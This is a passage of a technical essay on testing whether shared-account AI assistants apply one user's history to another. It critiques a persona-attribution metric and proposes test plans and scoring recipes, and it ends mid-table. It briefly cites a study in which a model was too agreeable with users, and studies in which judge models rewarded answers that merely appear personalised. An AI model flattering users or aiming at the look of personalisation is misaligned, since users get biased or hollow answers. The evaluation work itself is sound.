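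Turning a profile on and off is a weaker test than alternating two users, because any profile can change an answer. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 1,000 questions on which a model had been too agreeable under 20 personalisation conditions. The model showed a general tendency to agree in 57.8% of cases, and the effect depended on the specific profile in only 5.5%. Yet when the researchers reversed a preference stated in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. Hong and colleagues also found a mixture of general and profile-specific effects. Replacing the real profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of its effect on their judge's verdicts, so over half the effect came from the match between user and profile.

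Chance variation can look like a result, so each version of the question needs several runs. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models that answer surveys as invented people, changed one field of a profile at a time and compared the effect with the differences between repeated runs of the same profile. A tester can make the same comparison by asking the question five times as Ana and five times as Ben. If Ana's answers differ from one another as much as they differ from Ben's, the test has not shown that switching users changes the answers.

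### Choosing users, turn order and questions

Drift is easier to detect when the two users are very different. If an answer to a vegetarian recommends a steak marinade, it almost certainly draws on the other user's history. But people who live together often have similar incomes, tastes and plans, so the asker is less likely to notice an answer meant for the other person. A test with only distinct pairs would miss these subtler errors. It is better to include both kinds of pair and report them separately, since averaging them would hide the difference. PAT's 133 profiles allow 8,778 pairs, so there are plenty to choose similar ones from.

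Strict alternation produces the most user switches for a given number of turns, but it also changes the topic nearly every time it changes the user. Models have trouble with topic changes even when there is only one user. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined the openings of unrelated Multi-Session Chat conversations and asked models which earlier turns were relevant at the join, where the correct answer was none. GPT-4o mini chose at least one earlier turn at every join, o3 at 31% of joins, and GPT-4o at about 4%.

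GPT-4o's low figure suggests that topic changes alone explain little of the published drift, though picking out relevant turns on request is a different task from ignoring irrelevant ones while writing an answer. A tester using another model should add a sequence in which one user alternates between two topics. Ana could alternate between cooking and travel in one sequence, while in another she asks about cooking and Ben asks about travel. Both sequences have the same topic changes, but only the second has a change of user. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) similarly compares a history from a different task with one from the same task, whereas earlier work used an empty history for comparison. The tester could also give both users the same scenario.

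Long runs by one user are more realistic, since Ben may talk to the assistant all Sunday afternoon before Ana asks one question in the evening. They also give the software time to fill a profile with one person's details or write a summary. The published test was too short to cover summaries, because the system writes one only after a user's tenth conversation and each user had only ten turns. However, long runs include fewer switches between users in the same number of turns. Ten turns by Ben followed by ten by Ana contain one switch, compared with nineteen under strict alternation. Varying the length of the runs is a sensible compromise. At least some sequences should be long, since Yang, Zhu and colleagues found that privacy violations by multi-user agents increased over successive turns.

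A test with two users is simple to score because each asker has only one other user whose profile could be wrongly applied. But the average shared account in Song and colleagues' survey had about three users. With three equally active users, two-thirds of the pooled history comes from people other than the asker, compared with half when there are two. A third user also lets the tester see which other person's history affects the answer, perhaps the one who spoke last or the one who talks most.

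The wording of the questions may matter most. In one of Al-Ratrout and colleagues' examples, a musician asks which marketing channels to use "to promote my music". That wording reveals the asker's profession, so the assistant could tailor its answer without loading the right profile. The coffee-shop owner's question about craft workshops is a better test because it doesn't mention a coffee shop. A question about how long to boil an egg would be too neutral, since the answer shouldn't depend on who is asking.

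The most useful questions are ones both users could ask in the same words but with a different right answer for each. The questions should not repeat phrases from the profiles, or the assistant may answer correctly just by matching words. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* dealt with this problem by having crowdworkers rewrite the character descriptions as paraphrases, generalisations or more specific versions.

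### A test plan for a household of three

Suppose Cleo moves in with Ana and Ben. She is vegetarian like Ana but can't eat gluten. Ana and Cleo are similar, and Ben is very different from both. Cleo likes the bedroom at 21 degrees, halfway between Ana's 19 and Ben's 23.

The tester writes a short profile and ten ordinary requests for each person to build up a history. Everyone mentions their main preferences at least once, and one of Ana's requests is for a steak recipe for Ben's birthday. Each person makes one to four requests in a row before someone else takes over. After all thirty requests, the tester saves the assistant's state and restores it before every test question, so that no test answer can influence the next.

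The tester then asks twelve personal questions, such as "What should I cook on Saturday?" and "Set the bedroom to my usual temperature." The tester asks each one as Ana, as Ben and as Cleo, which serves as the swap test, and repeats this in all four cells of the two-by-two table. In the cell with a pooled history and no profile, the model gets identical input whoever asks, so any differences between the three answers are due to chance. The tester can use them to measure chance variation without extra runs.

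Four more questions concern the whole household, such as "What can we all eat on Sunday?" *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, distinguishes constraints that apply to everyone from those that apply to one person. A shared dinner has to be vegetarian and gluten-free, but the assistant shouldn't treat Ben as a vegetarian when he next asks for himself. The assistant should use several people's preferences to answer the household questions, so the tester should mark them separately from the personal ones.

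| Part | Questions | Identities | Conditions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | 12 | 3 | 4 | 144 |
| Household questions | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Fresh session | 12 | None | 1 | 12 |

One pass produces 172 answers. The tester prepares three orders of the history, each ending with a different person, and runs each order twice, for 1,032 answers in total. Software can collect these without supervision. The answers cover only one household, so a builder with time for more testing should write profiles for a second household before adding more questions for the first.

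## Scoring answers against the right and the wrong profile

After an interleaved test, the tester has to decide which user each of a large number of answers suits. Some are easy to judge. If Ana asks what to cook on Saturday and the assistant suggests a ribeye, the answer suits Ben. But a mushroom risotto would suit Ana and might suit Ben too, and few testers have time to weigh a thousand such cases by hand. Al-Ratrout and colleagues automated this judgment with a score called Persona Attribution Accuracy (PAA). PAA is useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, but it can give a bland answer the same score as one that fits the wrong person.

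### Persona lift, PAA and persona margin

PAA builds on the cosine similarity between an answer and a profile. The topic of a question can favour one user's profile, so it would be unreliable to count an answer as correct whenever it is more similar to the asker's profile than to the other user's. Suppose an accountant shares an assistant with a professional cook and asks how to make risotto. Any useful reply will be about food, so it will resemble the cook's profile whoever asks.

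To correct for the topic, Al-Ratrout and colleagues subtract the similarity of the reference answer, which is the dataset's model answer to the same question. For an answer y, a reference answer ref and a profile p, the persona lift is:

lift(y, p) = sim(y, p) − sim(ref, p)

The reference answer is also about risotto and resembles the cook's profile for the same reason, so the subtraction removes what the two answers share. With some made-up similarities:

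| | Accountant's profile (asker) | Cook's profile (other user) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Reference answer | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Persona lift | +0.02 | −0.01 |

This answer is much closer to the cook's profile by raw similarity, but slightly closer to the accountant's by lift. The lift result is fairer because the cook's history did not influence the answer.

The two summary scores follow from the lifts:

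PAA = share of answers for which lift(y, asker) > lift(y, other user)
Persona margin = average of lift(y, asker) − lift(y, other user)

PAA treats a narrow miss and a gross error alike, whereas the margin also reflects the size of the difference.

### What the published test found

Al-Ratrout and colleagues scored 300 answers in each of their three conditions:

| Condition | PAA | Answers counted as correct | Persona margin | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 |
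|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled history, no profile | 35.7% | 107 | −0.025 | 0.305 | 0.424 |
| Separate history, fixed profile | 60.3% | 181 | +0.018 | 0.300 | 0.417 |
| Separate history, updating profile | 61.3% | 184 | +0.020 | 0.312 | 0.429 |

BLEU-1 and ROUGE-1 measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Both scores hardly changed with routing (identifying the asker and loading only that person's profile and history), which the researchers take as a sign that routing did not lower the general quality of the answers. The small change also suggests that word overlap is a poor way to detect drift. The dataset's answers average 76 words, and changing a handful of them can switch the recommended dish from bean stew to ribeye.

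Another score compares each answer only with the asker's individual attributes. It rose from 0.371 with the pooled history to 0.425 with the fixed profile and 0.431 with the updating one. So the answers suited the asker better when the assistant had that person's profile and history.

Al-Ratrout and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the 35.7% in the first row. They assume chance would produce 50%, so they infer that the assistant "actively drifts toward the wrong user's persona". That inference depends on what an uninfluenced answer would score.

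### Why a score below 50% may not mean drift

The criterion is easier to examine after some rearranging. Let D be how far a text leans towards the asker:

D(y) = sim(y, asker's profile) − sim(y, other user's profile)

The condition lift(y, asker) > lift(y, other user) is then the same as:

D(y) > D(ref)

An answer passes only if it leans towards the asker more than the reference answer does. The references probably lean that way too, because the model that wrote them had the asker's profile in its prompt. D(ref) will therefore tend to be positive, and a generic answer will tend to fail.

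Here is a case where that happens:

| | Asker's profile | Other user's profile | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| Reference answer | 0.38 | 0.30 | +0.08 |
| Persona lift | −0.08 | −0.02 | |

The answer is closer to the asker's profile than to the other user's. Under PAA it still counts as wrong, because −0.08 is less than −0.02. The subtraction was meant to remove the effect of the topic, but it also removed the personalization that the reference writer added.

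This makes 50% a strange pass mark. An assistant that personalised as well as the model that wrote the references would beat them about half the time and score about 50%, but one that copied the references word for word would score 0%, because both lifts would always be zero.

In the conditions with separate histories, the software gave the model nothing from the other user, so that user's history could not have influenced any answer. Yet 119 of the 300 answers with the fixed profile were marked wrong, so a wrong mark alone is not evidence of drift.

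Some of the pooled condition's 193 wrong marks probably came from contamination and others from blandness, but the published figures don't show how many came from each. The hair-colour answer, where one user's Easter plans turned up in a rock fan's style advice, is a clear case of contamination. But Al-Ratrout and colleagues call their example with the musician and the coffee-shop owner representative, and describe both of its answers without routing as generic. The musician gets advice to use Instagram, TikTok and live streaming, and the coffee-shop owner gets the advice about artisans and a venue. Neither answer contains anything recognisable from the other user, although these were turns 15 and 16, when the pooled history already held plenty from both people.

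The average D of the references would show which user the pooled answers leaned towards on average. The persona margin is the average D of the answers minus the average D of the references, and for the pooled history it was −0.025. If the references' average D is above 0.025, the pooled answers also leaned towards the asker, but less strongly than the references did. If it is below 0.025, they leaned towards the wrong user. The researchers don't report this average, but anyone with the profiles and reference answers could calculate it without generating new answers.

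Answers with the fixed profile leaned 0.043 further towards the asker than answers from the pooled history. This improvement holds up even though the claim about where the assistant started doesn't, as long as the researchers scored every condition against the same references and profiles, because subtracting one margin from the other then cancels out the references.

### Using a neutral reference

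A better reference answer would cover the right topic and contain nothing personal. The fresh-session answer, written with no history or profile, meets both conditions, so the tester can use it instead of the dataset's reference answer.

Unlike the published test, this gives an expected PAA of exactly 50% when nothing about either user affects an answer. The answer and the neutral reference are then two draws from the same model given the same question, so each is equally likely to have the higher D, with ties counted as half. A score clearly below 50% would show drift towards the other user.

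In the worked case, suppose the fresh-session answer has similarities of 0.29 and 0.28, for a D of 0.01. The answer with a D of 0.02 now counts as correct. An answer about ribeye with similarities of 0.26 and 0.35 has a D of −0.09 and fails against either reference. The published test would need 300 extra answers.

A score near 50% would not rule out drift. A pooled history contains both the asker's turns and the other user's, so answers may shift in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. The tester can detect this by checking whether D varies more across the pooled answers than across repeated fresh-session answers to the same questions.

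*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) also has a 50% baseline, but gets it by assigning preferences at random. The benchmark tests whether a model can learn which style of answer a user prefers. Enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next. A judge's liking for persuasive writing therefore helps a model as often as it hurts, and a model that ignores the user wins half the time on average. Random assignment works for style, where any preference is plausible, but it would make little sense for preferences that follow from facts about the user, such as whether a vegetarian wants steak.

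The choice of baseline affects how much of the accuracy gap between the right and wrong profile counts as benefit and how much as harm. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to sort news articles using a compressed record of a user's past articles. The model was 10.1 percentage points more accurate with the user's own record than with a random stranger's. Compared with a model trained to work without any record, about 2.3 of those points were benefit from the right record and 7.9 were harm from the wrong one. When the baseline was instead the original model with the record hidden at test time, the split was 4.8 and 5.3.

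The gap also depends on who the other user is. It fell to 3.6 points when the other user had a similar record, and to 0.9 points for an artificial record that the researchers assembled from other people's articles to match the user's in category and text. A list of category labels, with no article text, reproduced 86% of the original gap. Romanova and colleagues measured accuracy at sorting articles, so these figures don't carry over to PAA, but PAA scores can also depend on which users are paired. Al-Ratrout and colleagues chose pairs with distinct profiles, which differ partly because the users talk about different things. Two PAA scores are comparable only if they come from the same pairs of users.

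### Whether routing or the profile did the work

Al-Ratrout and colleagues conclude that routing "alone accounts for nearly all of the personalization gain". Their main comparison can't establish this because it changes the history and the profile together. The best evidence on the question is the run without an onboarding profile, where PAA had reached only 41% after 20 turns.

If this run identified each asker correctly and kept the histories apart, routing without an onboarding profile raised PAA by about 5 points, from 35.7% to 41%. The onboarding profile then added the other 19 points, nearly four-fifths of the gain.

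The same supposition, that the histories were separate, creates a problem for the drift reading. The model scored well below 50%, and active drift would mean it was drifting towards a user whose words it had never received. Blandness is a much more natural explanation, since an assistant that knows little about the asker will write answers that would suit anyone.

The researchers left out too many details of this run to settle the matter. They don't say whether the histories were separate. If they were pooled, the assistant may have built a profile that mixed the two users, and we can't use the 41% to judge routing. They also don't say whether the 20 turns belonged to one user or to a pair, how many answers the 41% covers, or whether they scored answers against the original profile or the one the assistant had built. "After 20 turns" could mean that they scored only the answers at the end.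 If they scored one final answer from each of 15 pairs, the margin of error would be about 25 points either way.

Routing is still necessary in a shared home, because the software can't load Ana's profile unless it identifies her as the speaker. But a builder who adds only speaker recognition may not get most of the 25-point gain. It seems wise to plan for onboarding profiles as well.

### How precise the scores are

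Al-Ratrout and colleagues give no margins of error for PAA. If the 300 turns were independent, the usual formula for a 95% interval would apply:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.603 and n = 300, this is about 5.5 points either way. The turns aren't independent, though. Each pair of users supplies 20 of them, and if a pair's profiles are hard to tell apart, they are hard to tell apart on all 20 turns. Nobody has published the correlation between turns from the same pair. If it is 0.1, which is only an assumption, the margin grows by this factor:

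√(1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1) = √2.9 ≈ 1.7

That makes it about 9 points, and the 300 turns carry as much information as 103 independent ones. A correlation of 0.3 would make it about 14 points.

The difference of nearly 25 points between the pooled history and the fixed profile is too large to be noise under the assumption of 0.1. Its margin of error would be about 13 points if the two conditions had used unrelated questions, and it is probably smaller because they used the same ones. The fixed and updating profiles differ by one percentage point, or three turns out of 300, which is no reason to prefer either design. The 5-point difference between the pooled history and the run without an onboarding profile could also be due to chance.

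A tester can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole pairs, just as Romanova and colleagues resample whole users to calculate uncertainty. From 15 pairs, software draws 15 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference in PAA between two conditions. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because all of a pair's turns stay together, the interval accounts for any correlation between them.

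With so few pairs, the interval is itself uncertain, so a borderline result is doubtful. Romanova and colleagues used resampling to get an interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points for their 0.9-point gap. A conventional calculation from their three training runs gave −0.3 to 2.1, which includes zero. A tester would gain more from adding pairs than from collecting more turns from each pair.

### What the human raters judged

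Al-Ratrout and colleagues also asked two people to rate 50 of the answers, 25 from the pooled history and 25 from the updating profile. The raters saw each answer with its question and the asker's profile, in random order and without knowing which condition had produced it. They scored each answer from 1 (could be for anybody) to 5 (deeply personalised). The average was 2.32 for the pooled history and 3.70 for the updating profile, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

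This is good evidence that people notice the personalisation, but it doesn't show whose history shaped an answer, because the raters never saw the other user's profile. Someone who knows only that Ana is vegetarian can see that a ribeye doesn't suit her, but can't tell whether the suggestion came from Ben's history or from a model that recommends steak to everyone. Raters would give a low rating to both a generic answer and one shaped by another user's history.

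The two raters were within one point of each other on 72% of the 50 answers. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, since two people picking numbers at random would meet it 52% of the time. On the other 14 answers, the raters were at least two points apart.

The researchers take the ratings as validation of PAA. The updating profile scored better than the pooled history on both measures, but the researchers don't report how raters scored the answers that PAA marked as wrong, so we don't know whether the two measures agree on individual answers. They could check this quickly, since 50 answers have already been rated.

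### Other ways to score

A small change to the raters' task would make it a test of attribution. Instead of one profile, the judge sees both, unlabelled and in random order, and says which of the two users the answer is for. The judge needs a third option, "can't tell", for answers that would suit either. Bland answers then end up in a category of their own:

| Scorer | A bland answer | An answer that fits the other user |
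|---|---|---|
| PAA with the dataset's references | Usually wrong | Wrong |
| PAA with a neutral reference | Correct about half the time | Wrong |
| Rating against the asker's profile | Low | Low |
| Choice between two users | "Can't tell" | Other user |
| Search for listed attributes | No match | Match, if the answer states one |

Choosing between users also avoids a weakness of embeddings, which reflect topic more than suitability. Spohn and colleagues found that their embeddings often matched users by topic when the aim was to match them by style. For example, the profile of a keen vegetarian cook and a recipe for ribeye may get a fairly high similarity score because both are about cooking, although a person would immediately see the conflict.

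People also find this kind of matching hard. In *PosterMate* (2025), a study of AI agents that play members of a poster's audience, 100 evaluators tried to match pieces of feedback to the personas behind them. On average, 52.1% of evaluators correctly matched a piece of feedback on the text. They had trouble with suggested themes because one theme could satisfy several personas. A tester should expect many "can't tell" verdicts and shouldn't count them as judge errors.

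Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but its verdicts need checking. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as judges of whether an answer made proper use of a user's history. They had to separate answers that ignored relevant information from answers that used information they shouldn't have, which is close to separating blandness from drift. People recognised 94.4% of the answers that ignored something relevant, while the best model recognised 63.9%. The models labelled 26.6% of these answers as using information they shouldn't have. A judge that makes this error would report drift where there was only blandness, which is also the main fault of PAA.

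Judges that give scores also tend to reward the appearance of personalisation. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about them. A judge rated its answers at 1.78 on average, compared with 0.81 for ordinary ones. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that model judges rated personalised answers higher than people did, and that even the best judge's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.37. The people in that study rated 54.6% of personalised answers as no better than generic ones. Some of the judges strongly favoured answers that mentioned the user's traits outright. A recipe introduced with "As a vegetarian, you'll love this" may therefore score higher than an equally suitable one that doesn't mention the user's diet.

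The judge at least has to see the profiles. In the comparisons by Hong and colleagues, the judging model preferred the answer written without a profile 62.5% of the time when it couldn't see the user's profile, and 54.8% of the time when it could. Asking the judge how certain it is may also help. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), models that judged from a profile often disagreed with the real users, but agreed with them about 80% of the time when they reported high certainty. That result is for older models. A tester who keeps only the confident verdicts also has to report how many were left out.

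Another approach is to search the answers for particular facts. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) lists eight attributes for each of two people and uses a model to identify which of them a reply states. Four human annotators agreed with the model on 91.0% of 25 judgments. This method also needs a baseline, because some matches are coincidences. 5.4% of one model's replies and 3.9% of another's matched an attribute that appeared only in a profile the model hadn't received. A strict search would also miss a reply like "Try a ribeye with pepper sauce", which doesn't state that anyone likes steak.

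Hu and colleagues, whose agents could see other users' labelled preferences, used a stricter rule to trace errors to their source. They blamed another user's preference for a failure only if the output contained a specific value from that preference, the agent's own user had no preference supporting that value, and the value broke the requirement the agent had failed. A judge model then had to confirm the case all three times it checked. In one confirmed case, an agent ordered a milk tea hot because another user had once ordered it that way, although its own user's record asked for extra ice.

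They confirmed 401 cases among 11,713 failed tasks, or 3.4%. The figure depends on how strict the vote is. For one model's coding tasks, the rate rose from 10.7% to 17.1% when two votes out of three were enough. The rule works well for proving that contamination happened, but it is a poor measure of how often, because it misses any influence that leaves no specific value behind.

*How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) also reports a "Persona Attribution Accuracy", of 75%, but calculates it differently. It is the share of 44 messages that were closer to the profile of the persona that wrote them than to any of four other profiles, so chance would give 20%. The method uses no reference answer, and the personas are the speakers rather than the people asking. The 75% therefore can't be compared with the 61.3% for the updating profile.

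### Results on newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the PAA results on the models of late 2026, and GPT-4o, which produced them, is now old. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* comes closest to a replication. It shares a lead author with the original study and takes its 80 characters from the same dataset, but it uses newer open-weight models and replaces PAA with the list of attributes.

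In 1,939 replies about the person speaking, neither of the two models the study analysed attributed the other person's facts to the speaker. The prompts gave each person's name in four of the five conditions, so this suggests that the models can keep two people apart when the text identifies them. The study did not repeat the interleaved test, and its results don't show how the models would handle Ana's and Ben's turns in one unmarked history.

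Hu and colleagues report less reassuring results. All four of their models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v4-flash, sometimes applied another user's preference despite the labels and an instruction not to. Builders can't assume that a newer model has solved the problem, so they will have to score the model their product uses.

### A scoring recipe

The test plan for Ana, Ben and Cleo produces everything this scoring method needs. The method applies only to the personal questions, since an answer about a shared dinner should draw on everyone's profile.

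1. Collect the fresh-session answers. The plan's six passes give six for each question, and these serve as the neutral references.
2. For each answer to Ana, calculate D once with Ben as the other user and once with Cleo. Record the share of the six neutral references that have a lower D, counting ties as half. The average over all answers is a PAA for which 50% means no influence.
3. Show each answer to a judge with all three profiles in random order and no names. Ask whom it is for, and allow "can't tell". Repeat with the profiles in a different order, and treat a changed verdict as "can't tell". Include the fresh-session answers, to see how often the judge picks someone when there is nothing to find.
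4. Whenever the judge picks the wrong person, search the log of what the model received for the detail that gave the answer away. Count the case as confirmed drift only if that detail came from the other person's history or profile.
5. Have two people label about 50 answers in the same way as the judge, including some that the judge marked "can't tell". If they often disagree with the judge, use their labels and drop the judge's.
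6. Report the shares for the asker, for each other user and for "can't tell" separately in each condition, along with the number of confirmed cases. With ten or more households, resample whole households to get the margins of error. With only one or two, print each household's results and don't calculate an interval across them.

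## Testing whether another user's history changes the result

An answer can sound right for the asker while acting on another user's preferences. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to set the bedroom to her usual temperature, which is 19 degrees. It replies that the room will soon be comfortable, suggests a lentil soup, and sets the heating to 23 degrees, which is Ben's usual temperature. PAA compares the wording of an answer with the two profiles, so the soup suggestion could let this reply pass. Even if the reply had stated the temperature, "23" in place of "19" would have changed its embedding only slightly.

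The opposite error is possible too. When Ana orders steaks for Ben's birthday, the confirmation resembles Ben's profile, although the assistant did exactly what she asked.

To catch such cases, the tester has to check the result, whether that is the setting the assistant changed, the figure it reported or the fact it gave. This requires requests with a known right answer, which excludes much of what people ask assistants, such as where to go on holiday. Three research groups published tests of this kind in 2026. One used hospital databases and a Slack workspace, another used a simulated car, and the third used office chats.

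### Running the same request with and without the other user

The most direct way to test whether Ben's history changes Ana's result is to run her request twice, once with Ben's session in memory and once without. Yang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in *No Attacker Needed*. They set the temperature to zero and ran each case three times.

The researchers tested two agents. The first, EHRAgent, answers questions about patient records by writing database code, and they ran it on two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. EHRAgent saves each question with the code that answered it, and looks up the four most similar entries when a new question arrives. The second agent works in a simulated Slack workspace, where everyone's past conversations stay in the model's input.

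In the earlier session, a user always introduced a harmless convention that made sense for their own work. The researchers distinguish three types, according to whether the convention changes what a request means, how the agent handles the data, or what procedure it follows. These examples come from the hospital agent:

| Type | What the earlier user asked for | What a later user asked | What the later user got |
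|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Count microbiology cultures as lab tests | The five most frequent lab tests | A list that included cultures |
| Data handling | Report visits only as "zero" or "nonzero" | How many times a patient visited | "Nonzero" instead of 1 |
| Procedure | Count each patient once | The three most frequent procedures | A ranking by number of patients |

The next table gives the share of runs in which the earlier session changed the result:

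| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Data handling | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedure | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

The figure for data handling in Slack is low because conventions of this type were mostly about formatting, and an extra line at the end rarely makes a message wrong.

The experiment used only 34 conventions, which the researchers wrote by hand and paired with up to three later tasks each. They don't report the number of runs, but their percentages are consistent with 59 changed results in 99 runs on MIMIC-III, 87 in 123 on eICU and 31 in 54 on Slack, or 64% overall. If all runs that share a convention came out the same way, the Slack rate would have a margin of error of about 32 percentage points either way, because it covers only nine conventions. The differences between the datasets therefore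 mean little, but the overall rate is clearly far from zero.

The experiment measures how often an agent misuses a convention that is already in its context, not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers chose later tasks that were related to the convention, and kept only those the agent got right without it. EHRAgent's memory started with four entries, so after the earlier session it held five, of which the agent retrieved four. A random pick would have included the new entry 80% of the time, and the entry's similarity to the later question made retrieval almost certain.

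In a home, most requests would not bring up anything of the kind. If one request in fifty did, and the assistant misused the convention in 64% of those, about one request in 78 would go wrong. Someone who makes ten requests a day would get a wrong result roughly every eight days.

### A third run with a neutral session

Comparing two runs, one with Ben's session and one without, isn't enough to tell whether his convention changed the result. His session also adds more text on the same topic, which could change the result by itself.

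The topic of a history can by itself have a large effect. In the news-sorting test by Romanova and colleagues, a similar user's history beat the user's own by 4.6 points when only the similar user's history contained the article's category. In a test of personalised agents, *APeB* (2026) kept the query and the candidate items fixed in 500 sessions and changed only the history. With a random stranger's history, all three models performed about the same as with no history, while the user's own history helped substantially. A tester who adds an unrelated session and sees no change has therefore learned little about the effect of a related one.

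The remedy is a third run with a neutral session, in which Ben asks about the same thing without stating his convention. For the hospital agent, the neutral session would be a stored question about frequent lab tests that doesn't mention cultures. If Ana's result is wrong only in the run with Ben's full session, his convention caused the error.

*No Attacker Needed* includes no such run. Many of its wrong answers still show signs of the convention, because an agent would be unlikely to answer "nonzero" to a plain question about the number of visits unless it had copied the idea. Cases where the agent returned no answer are harder to attribute.

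### Errors that nobody notices

On eICU, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, but in 41% of the failures on MIMIC-III, the agent produced no answer. The researchers attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complicated structure, which often prevents code altered by another user's convention from running. On eICU, the altered code usually runs but returns the wrong number.

A wrong number is worse than an error message, because the user has no reason to doubt it. If the assistant tells Ana that it can't find her usual temperature, she loses a few seconds. If it silently picks 23 degrees, she may not notice until the middle of the night. Testers should count wrong answers and error messages separately, because a new version with fewer error messages may just be giving more wrong answers.

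### When a convention applies to everyone

Some of the 34 conventions are arguably meant to apply to other people too. In one Slack case, a user tells the agent that "in our workspace" the #general channel is only for official announcements. A colleague later asks it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general, and the agent posts in #random instead. The researchers count this as contamination, but a new employee who had heard the same rule might well have done the same, or at least asked first.

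The same problem comes up at home. "I like the bedroom at 23" is about Ben, while "we're keeping the heating at 19 this month" is about the flat, and an assistant would be wrong to ignore the second statement when Ben asks for heat. The tester should decide who each statement applies to before running the test, and drop any statement if two people disagree about who it applies to.

A working convention is also an instruction, and models learn to follow instructions, so they may carry over a liking for steak less often than a convention. To adapt the test to a home, the tester can write household conventions whose results software can check. Ben might say that by "dinner" he means nine o'clock, that he wants oven temperatures in Fahrenheit, or that the assistant should order missing ingredients without asking. Ana then asks for a reminder an hour before dinner, an oven temperature and a recipe.

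### Checking the final settings of a car

In *VehicleMemBench*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) test how assistants handle personal tastes. They created 50 groups of three people who share a car, and used language models to write each group's conversations. A group's history averages about 93,000 tokens, and two-thirds of its storylines have nothing to do with the car. The occupants talk only to each other and mention their preferences in passing, so the assistant has to rely on overheard remarks, which is harder than remembering commands.

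Each group has ten requests, for 500 in total. The agent can call 111 functions in a simulated car, including controls for seats, lights, navigation and air conditioning. Software then compares every setting with what the correct commands would have produced. All settings except a few text fields have to match exactly, so an agent that warms the right seat but also opens a window fails. No judge reads the reply, so its wording doesn't affect the result.

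The method needs correct target settings, though. Language models wrote the 500 reference commands, and annotators found mistakes in 62 of them, which the researchers then corrected. A builder who copies the method will probably need to fix about one target in eight.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best results of the twelve models. The kind of memory it used made a large difference:

| Memory given to Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Requests with exactly the right settings |
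|---|---|
| The correct preference, supplied by the researchers | 90.6% |
| Supermemory | 65.8% |
| Its own running summary | 64.8% |
| LightMem | 60.7% |
| Its own list of labelled entries | 57.4% |
| MemOS | 56.1% |
| Mem0 | 52.1% |
| Memobase | 29.4% |
| None | 19.4% |

The run with the correct memory is worth including in any test of this kind. In that run, the agent still lost about 9 points through errors in operating the car. It lost another 26 when it used its own summaries, because it failed to record or find the preference. Without that run, a builder might spend months on memory when the fault was in how the agent calls functions.

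These models are no longer the newest, and current ones may do better. But among the models tested, newer versions in the same family gained little. GLM-5 scored 55.0% with its own summaries, the same as GLM-4.7.

### Whether conflicts between occupants were the hard part

The requests fall into five categories. In a preference conflict, two occupants want different settings for the same device and the agent has to apply the right person's. The other four can all arise with a single user: a preference that holds only under some condition, such as at night; an indirect reference such as "my usual calming atmosphere"; a preference that has changed; and an earlier statement that the user has corrected. These are Gemini's scores:

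| Category | Requests | Correct memory | Own summary | LightMem | Supermemory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between occupants | 149 | 92.6% | 67.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Conditional preference | 102 | 87.3% | 62.8% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Indirect reference | 97 | 92.8% | 61.9% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| Changed preference | 90 | 90.0% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 70.8% |
| Corrected statement | 62 | 88.7% | 69.4% | 61.3% | 74.2% |

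Conflicts were among the easier categories for most memory systems, and conditional preferences were usually the hardest. Qwen3-Max, using its own summaries, scored 67.8% on conflicts and 52.0% on conditional preferences. The researchers conclude that interference between users is not the main difficulty.

The evidence for this is mixed. With Gemini's own summaries, conflicts scored 67.8% and the other four categories together scored about 63.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. With LightMem, conflicts were the worst category, 37 points below the score with the correct memory. Whether users interfere with each other seems to depend a good deal on the memory system, so a builder can't assume the general conclusion holds for a particular product.

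The scores also don't measure how often the car adopted another occupant's setting. Gemini failed about 32% of the conflict requests when using its own summaries, but it may have set a value nobody wanted or changed the wrong device. The researchers sorted failures by hand into memory errors (63.9% of the total), unnecessary calls, wrongly executed calls and unfinished tasks. None of these categories distinguishes another occupant's setting from other wrong settings.

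A builder can add that check with very little extra work. When the assistant sets the wrong temperature in Ana's bedroom, software can compare it with everyone else's preference. A setting of 23 matches Ben's preference and 21 matches Cleo's, while 25 matches nobody's and points to an ordinary mistake. Some matches will be coincidences, so the tester should also run the same requests with no memory to see how often matches occur by chance.

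### Questions whose answer depends on who asks

Many assistants answer questions without changing any settings. For these, *GroupMemBench* assigns each question to a particular asker, and the right answer can depend on who asks. The questions are about invented office chats in technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing, each with 30,000 messages and 6 to 18 participants. A GPT-5 judge compared the assistants' answers with the correct ones, and agreed with the researchers on 99 of the 100 answers they checked.

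The first-person questions are closest to persona drift. They use "I" or "my", so the assistant has to know who is speaking. *Propose, Verify, Commit* (discussed below) counts 49 of them, which makes it possible to turn the published percentages back into numbers of answers:

| System | All questions | First-person questions | Correct out of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
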